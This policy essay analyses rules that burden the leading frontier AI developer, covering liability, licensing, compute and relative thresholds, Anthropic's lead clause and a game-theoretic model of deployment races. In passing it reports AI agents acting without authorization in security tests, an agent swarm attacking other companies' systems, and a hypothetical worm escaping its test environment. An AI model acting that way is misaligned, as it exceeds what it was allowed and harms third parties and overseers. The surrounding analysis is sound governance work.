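# Governance regimes that place downside risk on the frontier AI leader

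## Who bears the risk when one AI developer is ahead

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and at any moment one of them is ahead of the rest. Governments that want to limit the dangers of these systems can spread the burden across the industry, or they can adopt rules that burden the leading company more than its rivals, for example by making it pay for accidents, wait for permission or answer investigators first. A *leader-targeted rule* is one whose expected burden is higher for the leader than for followers, whether because of its wording or because of how it works in practice. This burden is called *downside risk*, and it includes damages, forfeited capital, delay, refusal of a licence, investigation, and anything else a developer may have to bear because of its position or its models.

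Some people predict that rules placing downside risk on the leading AI developer would slow the race between developers, because leading would be worth less. Others predict instead that developers would deliberately avoid taking the lead, or hide what they have built.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

The *frontier leader* is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, including internal models, which a company uses itself but doesn't offer to customers. A *follower* is a developer behind the leader that could still catch up, and the *lead* is the distance between them. The *prize* is what a developer gains from arriving first rather than second. It is smaller than the technology's total value because the company in second place may still earn a great deal.

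Most public evidence suggests that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is ahead. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on November 17, 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. Two months earlier, Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called Anthropic the current winner because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was "beating OpenAI at its own game".

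Both judgments concern the models the companies sell, but the definition of the leader also covers models they keep internal. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that the two companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Public rankings leave those models out, so the company ranked second could well be first if they were counted. The order can also change without outsiders noticing. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorization during security tests. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. Anthropic is a reasonable guess for the leader in late 2026, but that guess would be a weak basis for a fine.

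### Why developers race

A developer that reaches the market early wins customers and investors, but if its system causes an accident, other people bear much of the loss. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

In a small example that came to light in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident did almost no economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The New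 York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) similarly warns that digital infrastructure and the essential systems society runs on are at risk if researchers cannot keep models from going rogue.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a race. Developers A and B compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses to work fast or carefully. If only one works fast, it takes the whole prize; otherwise they split it. Each developer that works fast also creates an expected harm of 12, of which A bears 1, B bears 1 and the public bears 10. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

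| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 9 |
| **A fast** | 9, −1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by working fast whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 3 instead of −1 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both work fast and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful, and the public faces an expected harm of 20. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

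The table doesn't show that a large enough disaster would ruin the developers too, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that racing and mutual restraint can both be equilibria when firms share that danger.

### The 2026 debate about pacing

The question became public in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They described each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace, but did not ask anyone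 to slow down yet. The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,386 by mid-September.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest, and Axios reported that his company had helped to shape the wording. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that compares the number of signers with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Support was strongest at the company that seems to be ahead, and the tally is compatible with several explanations. The people nearest the frontier may be the most alarmed by it, or Anthropic may always have hired people who worry about safety. A leader also has an interest in a slowdown that keeps every company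 in its current position.

Amodei's essay followed in September. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up, and he stressed that it does not mean halting training. He first proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic did immediately and unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that developers could use the time gained from coordinated pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

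That last promise is close to what the critics dislike. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but says the plan's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", partly because the company already does much of the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of everyone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, "a ruse". Shortly before the letter appeared, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discussed what happens if a few frontier labs come to dominate the field. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the critics that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good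 reply to an accusation of bad faith, but it leaves open who would gain from the rules, because a sincere proposal can still suit the company that makes it.

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company with good safety practices does more to pull its competitors along when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A rule that slows the leader would therefore slow the whole field if the lead itself is what makes everyone hurry, but it may let a less careful developer take the lead if the current leader is the most careful.

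### Liability, licensing and scrutiny

Amodei wants developers to slow down together, and the signatories of the letter want the tools for doing so ready in case they are needed, since competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. A burden on the leader instead changes what each company gets from being ahead, so it needs no agreement among them, though it needs a government able to impose it.

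*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm that one causes. Under *strict liability*, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were; the usual example is a tiger's owner. This rule makes an AI developer pay the whole external cost of its accidents, provided it has the money. Under *negligence*, a person pays only after failing to take reasonable care, like a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message. Victims therefore bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Either rule can put more of the burden on the leader, since the first company to release a new ability is likely to be the first to have the accidents that come with it.

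*Licensing* means that nobody may do something until an authority permits it. For example, an airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments model AI regulation on agencies like the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration and require frontier models to undergo technical testing. Under licensing, a developer has to wait for a decision and may be refused. If only the most capable models need a licence, the leader waits while its followers close the gap.

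*Scrutiny* covers inspections, audits and investigations. If a tax office examines the largest returns first, for example, big taxpayers lose time and privacy even when the inspectors find nothing wrong. Amodei's plan would subject every frontier AI company to scrutiny by outside evaluators working inside the company. Karpf doubts that they would be much of a burden, because bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei gives, have force only through a government requirement, and because evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there.

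### A toll and a weight

Suppose the organisers of a long-distance race charge a toll to whoever is in front. The leader can stop paying by dropping back, and whoever takes the lead then starts to pay. Now suppose they instead tie a weight to one named runner. She carries it whatever her position, and a runner who overtakes her carries nothing.

A *role-based burden* places the downside risk on whichever developer is in the lead, while an *identity-based burden* stays with particular firms even if a rival overtakes them.

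In the example of A and B, a charge of 5 on any developer that is alone in front reduces the payoff from working fast against a careful rival from 9 to 4, which is less than the 5 from being careful as well. Two careful developers then have no reason to change course. Two fast ones have no reason either, since 3 still beats −1, so the charge makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the charge applies only to A, B still gets 9 by racing against a careful A, and therefore races. The numbers are made up, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Followers have a reason to slow down when the burden passes to whoever leads next, whereas a burden on one firm gives its rivals an opening.

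Actual proposals are harder to classify. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option that would require frontier companies to devote at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. This rule would apply equally to all frontier companies, so it would single out neither the leader nor a named firm. Another option would cap the level of risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors. The group considers the cap the better rule if a government runs it well, but also more open to abuse, because a government could use it against a company it dislikes. A rule that names no company can therefore still burden one in particular if officials have enough discretion.

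### What a developer does when leading costs more

Some people expect a burden on the leader to slow the race because it would make being first less valuable relative to being second. Developers would then have less reason to take risks to get ahead. This applies to followers too, provided they expect to bear the burden once they take the lead. The leader could then slow down with less fear that someone will rush past.

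Those who expect trailing and concealment can accept every step of that argument except the last. If second place carries a smaller burden than first, a developer may aim for second, which is *strategic trailing*. Or it may take first place and practice *concealment*, which means hiding or understating its capabilities or risks, or declining to investigate them, in order to avoid a burden. In the example, a developer that works fast while looking careful still gets its 9, because it avoids the toll. Developers outside the rule could also move ahead if the companies under it hang back. Amodei opposes an outright stop to AI development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the technology first, and the same fear applies to a toll that only some developers face.

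The two camps agree that the burden makes leading less attractive, but disagree about which response is easiest for a developer. The answer depends largely on how much outsiders can see of internal models and on whether followers believe the burden will pass to them. Both predictions could even prove correct under the same rule. A company might release new models more slowly while still building at full speed in private, and anyone watching the public rankings would think the race had slowed.

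## How a rule comes to fall on the leader

A lawmaker who wants the leader to carry more of the burden has to define the leader in terms a court or inspector can check. There are four main ways to do this. An *absolute threshold* is a fixed line above which duties apply, such as an amount of revenue or of training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). A *relative threshold* compares a developer's model with other developers' models, so the line moves with the frontier. A *marginal-risk test* measures only the danger a model adds to what already available models make possible. Under a *leader-conditional duty*, a developer accepts an obligation only while it is ahead.

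### Fixed lines in three state laws

California's SB 53 uses two absolute thresholds. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

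Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

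New York's RAISE Act, which the state can enforce from January 2027, now uses the same two thresholds. It applies to developers who make their models available in New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators originally defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they switched to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, also requires large developers to have a current disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model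 in the state.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The developer that trains the biggest models is the first to cross a compute threshold, even though none of these laws mentions a leader. Suppose that every developer's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that a follower uses 1/*k* as much as the leader. The follower crosses the threshold ln *k* / ln *g* years after the leader, because its compute must first grow by a factor of *k*. If compute quadruples every year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute crosses one year later, and a follower with a tenth crosses about 20 months later. Once a follower has crossed, the threshold applies equally to both developers.

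An absolute threshold therefore targets the leader only during the gap before other developers reach it. A leader that slows down would still become subject to the rule, only later.

The revenue threshold is a worse guide to who is ahead. A start-up that trained the world's best model but had sold little would have only the lighter duties, while a rich company with a mediocre model above 10²⁶ operations would have all of them. Compute can mislead too, because a model can gain capability by doing more computation each time someone uses it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that such a model might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. California's compute threshold would miss that model even if it were the best in the world.

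The California legislature wanted its law to follow the frontier. A stated aim was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had advised lawmakers to plan for such changes, including replacing the metric. If the legislature kept raising the compute threshold as models grew, the threshold would in effect become relative to the frontier, though it would adjust slowly. But the legislature also acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, which is a good reason to leave the threshold where it is. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California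 has to make.

### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act uses both a relative and an absolute threshold. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

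The definition moves with the frontier, but it doesn't single out one company. "The most advanced models" is plural, and a regulator could draw the group narrowly or widely. Bommasani and colleagues, who also define frontier models as the most capable ones, named eight examples from eight companies in March 2025. The presumption is wider still, because its threshold is a tenth of California's and so covers followers that SB 53 does not cover. In practice the threshold probably matters more than the definition, because a developer can count its own operations but has to guess what its rivals' best models can do.

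Under a relative threshold, a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon may no longer be covered once a rival releases a better one, even though it is still dangerous. An absolute threshold would still cover it. The best defence of a relative threshold is practical, since regulators have few staff, new dangers tend to appear at the frontier first, and a fixed threshold will eventually cover far more models than anyone can inspect.

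Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code normally expects an independent outside evaluation, but a developer may skip it by showing that its new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. This exemption helps followers less than it seems to. The leader's newest model has nothing to be compared with, but a follower can use the leader's model as a reference only if it knows that model well, including its design and safeguards. Developers normally have that knowledge only of their own models and of those whose inner workings are public.

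A follower that catches up with a rival's closed model therefore can't rely on the rival's evaluation and has to commission its own. The leader has to commission one for each large jump in capability but may not need one for minor updates. The provision benefits any company that stays close to its own earlier work, whether it leads or follows.

### Danger added to what already exists

A marginal-risk test falls much more heavily on the first developer to reach a dangerous capability. Its model adds all of the risk from that capability, while a rival's model that can do the same thing six months later adds almost none.

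AI companies have written versions of this test into their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, allows the company to argue that its systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits going ahead would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

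The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a clause with the same logic. OpenAI could lower its safeguards after confirming that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without such protections. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but they don't limit the total danger. Two companies can each treat the other's model as unavoidable and correctly conclude that stopping alone wouldn't remove the danger. Together they would then create a risk that neither could have justified by itself.

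Small steps cause a similar problem. Suppose a regulator examines any model that adds more than 5 units of danger to the best model already available. It would examine a single release that adds 40 units, but none of ten successive releases that add 4 units each, even though the total is the same, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Companies that update their models every few weeks would avoid examination this way without intending to.

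The remedy is to stop the baseline from moving, and two of the documents already do this in places. When Anthropic defines a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it suggests a comparison with a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023", so ten small advances since then would count as one large one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a library book. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

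### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's policy does tie a delay to being in the lead. An appendix on competitors describes a scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", in which Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

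"Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research. A developer's models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would have without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling and further acceleration is likely to follow.

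In a second scenario, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic promises in that case to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does. It makes no firm promise for the case that most worries people concerned about races, where rivals are close behind and careless. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case, and writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

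Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi is right in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the unconditional commitment is gone, but he overstates the change when he complains that the company commits to safety only when it is in the lead, because it also promises to match careful competitors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *responsible scaling policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.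 On that account, the old promise was already conditional, and the new version spells out the conditions.

It is doubtful that the lead clause will ever apply. The first condition may be close to being met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic reported that it had met the research threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models". A document published a day earlier with its newest model stated that this model had probably not met the threshold. The second condition is much further from being met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will hardly ever have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

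Lotz reports that Anthropic has nonetheless put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei did not attribute the delay to the lead clause. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on improving later models. If "the frontier" means the whole industry's, this duty also applies only to the leader, and it is more realistic than the lead clause because it doesn't require proof of what rivals will do next.

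These promises bind only Anthropic. They look like a role-based burden because they depend on who is ahead, but a rival that took the lead would owe nothing under them, so they give it no reason to slow down.

### Five developers at two dates

An example with invented numbers shows how far the four rules can diverge. Five developers each have one current model. The table gives each model's training compute, in units of 10²⁶ operations, and its score on a test of how much harm it could help someone do.

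| | Compute, 2027 | Danger score, 2027 | Compute, 2028 | Danger score, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 3 | 60 | 9 | 72 |
| **Birch** | 1.5 | 48 | 12 | 75 |
| **Cedar** | 0.8 | 45 | 6 | 71 |
| **Elm** | 0.3 | 35 | 3 | 62 |
| **Fir** | 0.1 | 20 | 1.2 | 50 |

Before Alder's 2027 model came out, the best model on the market scored 50. Over the following year the best score rose from 60 to 64, 68, 71, 72 and finally 75. Each of the five developers has promised to delay further work while it leads by more than 10 points.

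| Rule | Whom it covers in 2027 | Whom it covers in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute:** more than 10²⁶ operations | Alder, Birch | All five |
| **Relative:** within 5 points of the best score | Alder | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| **Marginal:** more than 5 points above the best model already available | Alder | Nobody |
| **Leader-conditional:** more than 10 points ahead of every rival | Alder | Nobody |

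In 2027 every rule covers Alder, and three of them cover nobody else. A year later the absolute threshold covers even Fir, whose model is less dangerous than Alder's was in 2027. The marginal-risk test has stopped working because no single release added more than 4 points, though together they added 15. The promise to delay has also lapsed, even though the danger has grown, because it depended on the size of the lead and Birch leads by only 3 points.

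### Who decides who leads

The table assumes that somebody knows all the scores. A developer knows how much compute it has used, and an inspector could check its records, but a relative threshold also depends on what the developer's rivals have built. Alder, for example, can't plan for a rule that will cover it only if Birch's next model is disappointing. Relative thresholds conflict with two of the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review: whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

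Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself judges both whether its models are highly capable and whether it has a significant lead. Even outsiders with good access may disagree about such judgments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to extensive non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the research threshold. A duty to delay would have depended on whether they had. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, when the threshold is 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

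Internal models make it harder to identify the leader. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release. The company admitted that it had become less confident in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. If a developer can't measure its own lead, a regulator that ranks developers by their released models has little chance of measuring it.

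Suppose that in 2028 Cedar also has an unreleased model that scores 90. If the regulator knew about it, only Cedar would be within 5 points of the best score, so Alder and Birch would escape the relative threshold. Cedar would lead by 15 points and would have to keep its promise to delay. If the regulator didn't know, it would keep treating Birch as the leader. Under the marginal-risk test, Cedar could then release the new model's abilities in steps of 4 points without ever being examined.

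Absolute thresholds work better here because they can apply to training. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and large developers must report on their internal use. The public still learns less, because the transparency report isn't due until the developer releases the model. The European position is less clear. Ansari cites research concluding that the AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply to the everyday use of these systems.

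The leader may also differ from one field to another. Anthropic's lead clause depends only on automated AI research, so a similar clause would not require a delay from a company that was far ahead in biology but third in AI research. An overall ranking could also miss that company. A regulator could instead set a separate threshold for each danger, which would identify the company with the most dangerous model in each field. But these might all be different companies, and if most frontier developers carry the burden at once, none of them has much reason to avoid the lead.

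## Liability for the first to deploy

A government that makes whoever deploys first liable for the harm that follows puts the downside risk on the leader without having to identify the leader in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) calculates how large this liability would have to be to stop a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

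### Why a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. He mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for companies. The game ends when one of them deploys. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a working AGI, which tends to grow over time.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
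- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. Longer safety research makes π higher.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is misaligned.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The follower deploys nothing but still loses *D* in a catastrophe, so *D* cancels when a player compares leading with following. The difference in payoff is the expected prize, (1 − 2*S*)π*V*, minus the cost *I*. Leading becomes the better choice once *V* exceeds a race threshold of *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

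A catastrophe ten times worse would not change this threshold. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. The harm from war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive.

A leader with no rival would deploy only if its own payoff was positive, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). A social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who cares equally about both players, would add their payoffs and so count *D* twice. The planner's threshold for *V* is (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π.

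Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The race threshold is then 12.5, the leader's own break-even point is 37.5, and the planner's threshold is 62.5. If *V* is 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20. Both would get zero if nobody deployed, yet each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range of *V* between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, shows that this region exists exactly when *D* exceeds *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)), so any *D* above zero is enough when the winner takes everything.

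The result depends heavily on each player expecting the other to deploy. Tan assumes this because his game starts when the race is already under way. If the players could still persuade each other to wait, *D* would matter again, because they would be comparing deployment with a world without a catastrophe. This is why Fudenberg and Koh find that a shared danger sometimes supports restraint.

### A liability that only the leader pays

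If the leader must also pay *P* when its AGI turns out to be misaligned, its expected payoff falls by (1 − π)*P* while the follower's is unchanged, so the penalty doesn't cancel. The race threshold rises to (*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π). When *S* = 0, this threshold equals the planner's if *P* = 2*D*.

The table uses the same numbers as before. The last column assumes that *V* doubles every year while π stays at 0.8.

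| Liability | Race threshold | Delay compared with no liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | none |
| 50 | 25 | 1 year |
| 100 | 37.5 | 1.6 years |
| 200 | 62.5 | 2.3 years |

The leader must pay 200, though the follower loses only 100, because in a race the leader's own loss cancels out of its decision and the liability has to replace both losses. A leader that wasn't racing would already take its own loss into account, so it would only need to pay for the follower's. With *n* players, the liability would have to be *nD*.

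In Tan's model, the liability payment goes to neither player. If the leader had to pay it to the follower as compensation, a liability of 100 would be enough, because the payment would make second place more attractive as well as first place less attractive. Courts usually award damages to the victims, but if the players are companies, most of the victims are members of the public, whose losses Tan's planner does not count. Those losses would have to be added to the 2*D*.

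### Collecting the money in advance

A company can't pay damages if it has destroyed the economy, and after a worse catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect them. Tan therefore wants a regulator to take money from the leader before deployment. An independent custodian could hold it in escrow, or a legally separate company could hold it under a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a specified event happens. The leader would get the money back after a safe deployment, but would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

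This rule differs from Tan's formula, in which the leader pays only if the AGI is misaligned. In the example, that happens 20% of the time. If an uncertified leader is certain to forfeit the money, the whole amount counts against deployment, so 2(1 − π)*D* is enough, which is 40 instead of 200.

Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2*D* if *D* were the cost of global ruin. Certain forfeiture is cheaper, but it would require the regulator to estimate π, which the 2*D* rule does not. The developer can also avoid the loss by obtaining the certificate, so certain forfeiture would encourage it to wait for certification, which might not come when *V* reached the planner's threshold.

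Kapelko also points out that Tan's remedies need an authority able to enforce them, and no authority has that power over countries. A government could more easily impose them on companies within its borders.

Tan also admits that a leader may rationally accept the forfeit if winning brings total strategic dominance. With a liability of 200, the leader in the example deploys whenever *V* exceeds 62.5. This would be harmless if *V* measured benefits to society, because the planner would deploy too, but part of the value of dominance is taken from the loser. If *V* is 80 and half of it comes at the follower's expense, society gains only 40 from a working AGI, yet the leader still deploys.

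Tan proposes sharing the prize, for example through a *windfall clause*, a promise to distribute exceptional profits from AI. If the follower received 40% of the value, the race threshold would be 62.5 without any liability. Sharing can also be combined with liability, and a liability of 50 would be enough if the follower received 30%.

### Developers that trust themselves more than their rivals

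So far both players have had the same chance of building an aligned AGI. If one believes its chance is higher than its rival's, it has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities.

If a developer estimates its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the premium is 5 and the developer's race threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it estimates the rival's chance at 0.7, the threshold falls to zero, and it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it, only to keep the rival from going first. A liability of 200 would then raise the threshold only to 50, and raising it to 62.5 would take a liability of 250.

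The premium grows with *D*, so the developers most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. A limited disaster that convinced everyone that AGI was more dangerous could therefore speed up the race, unless it also led governments to change the payoffs. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They can't all be right that their own company is safer than the others, but one of them may be, and a liability that holds that company back would do some damage.

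Overconfidence also weakens liability directly. A developer that wrongly puts π at 0.95 expects to pay 10 on a liability of 200, when the true figure is 40, and it races once *V* reaches about 21. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns of a similar "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that judge their models safest, even if irrationally. A certain forfeit of 40 does not shrink when the developer underestimates the risk, so the same overconfident developer would wait until *V* reached about 53.

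### From the model to the courts

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them, already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. If the company had taken reasonable precautions, the owners of the machines would bear the loss under negligence but not under strict liability. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add to the list.

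Neither rule singles out the leader. In Tan's game only one player deploys, so a liability on the player that deploys always falls on the leader. In the real market, a follower may release a similar model six months later and face the same liability. If both expect to pay, part of the burden cancels, as *D* does, and the disadvantage of going first shrinks.

The leader faces some extra risk under negligence law. Courts treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. A follower can copy the leader's safeguards and then point to them in court, but the first company to release a new capability has no established practice to follow. The follower's advantage may be modest, because a lawsuit can take years and followers won't wait for the verdict.

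The leader may also cause harm by pushing its rivals to move faster. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first lab liable for harm that the resulting race later causes. Ordinary liability therefore covers a leader's own accidents but not its effect on its rivals' pace.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies published a bill for American states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

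- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The casualties could result from a single event or add up over 12 months.

The bill covers developers that control a general-purpose model capable of such harm and have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, though a state could choose a different threshold. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Businesses that only use or build on the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. The accompanying summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims would find it very hard to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

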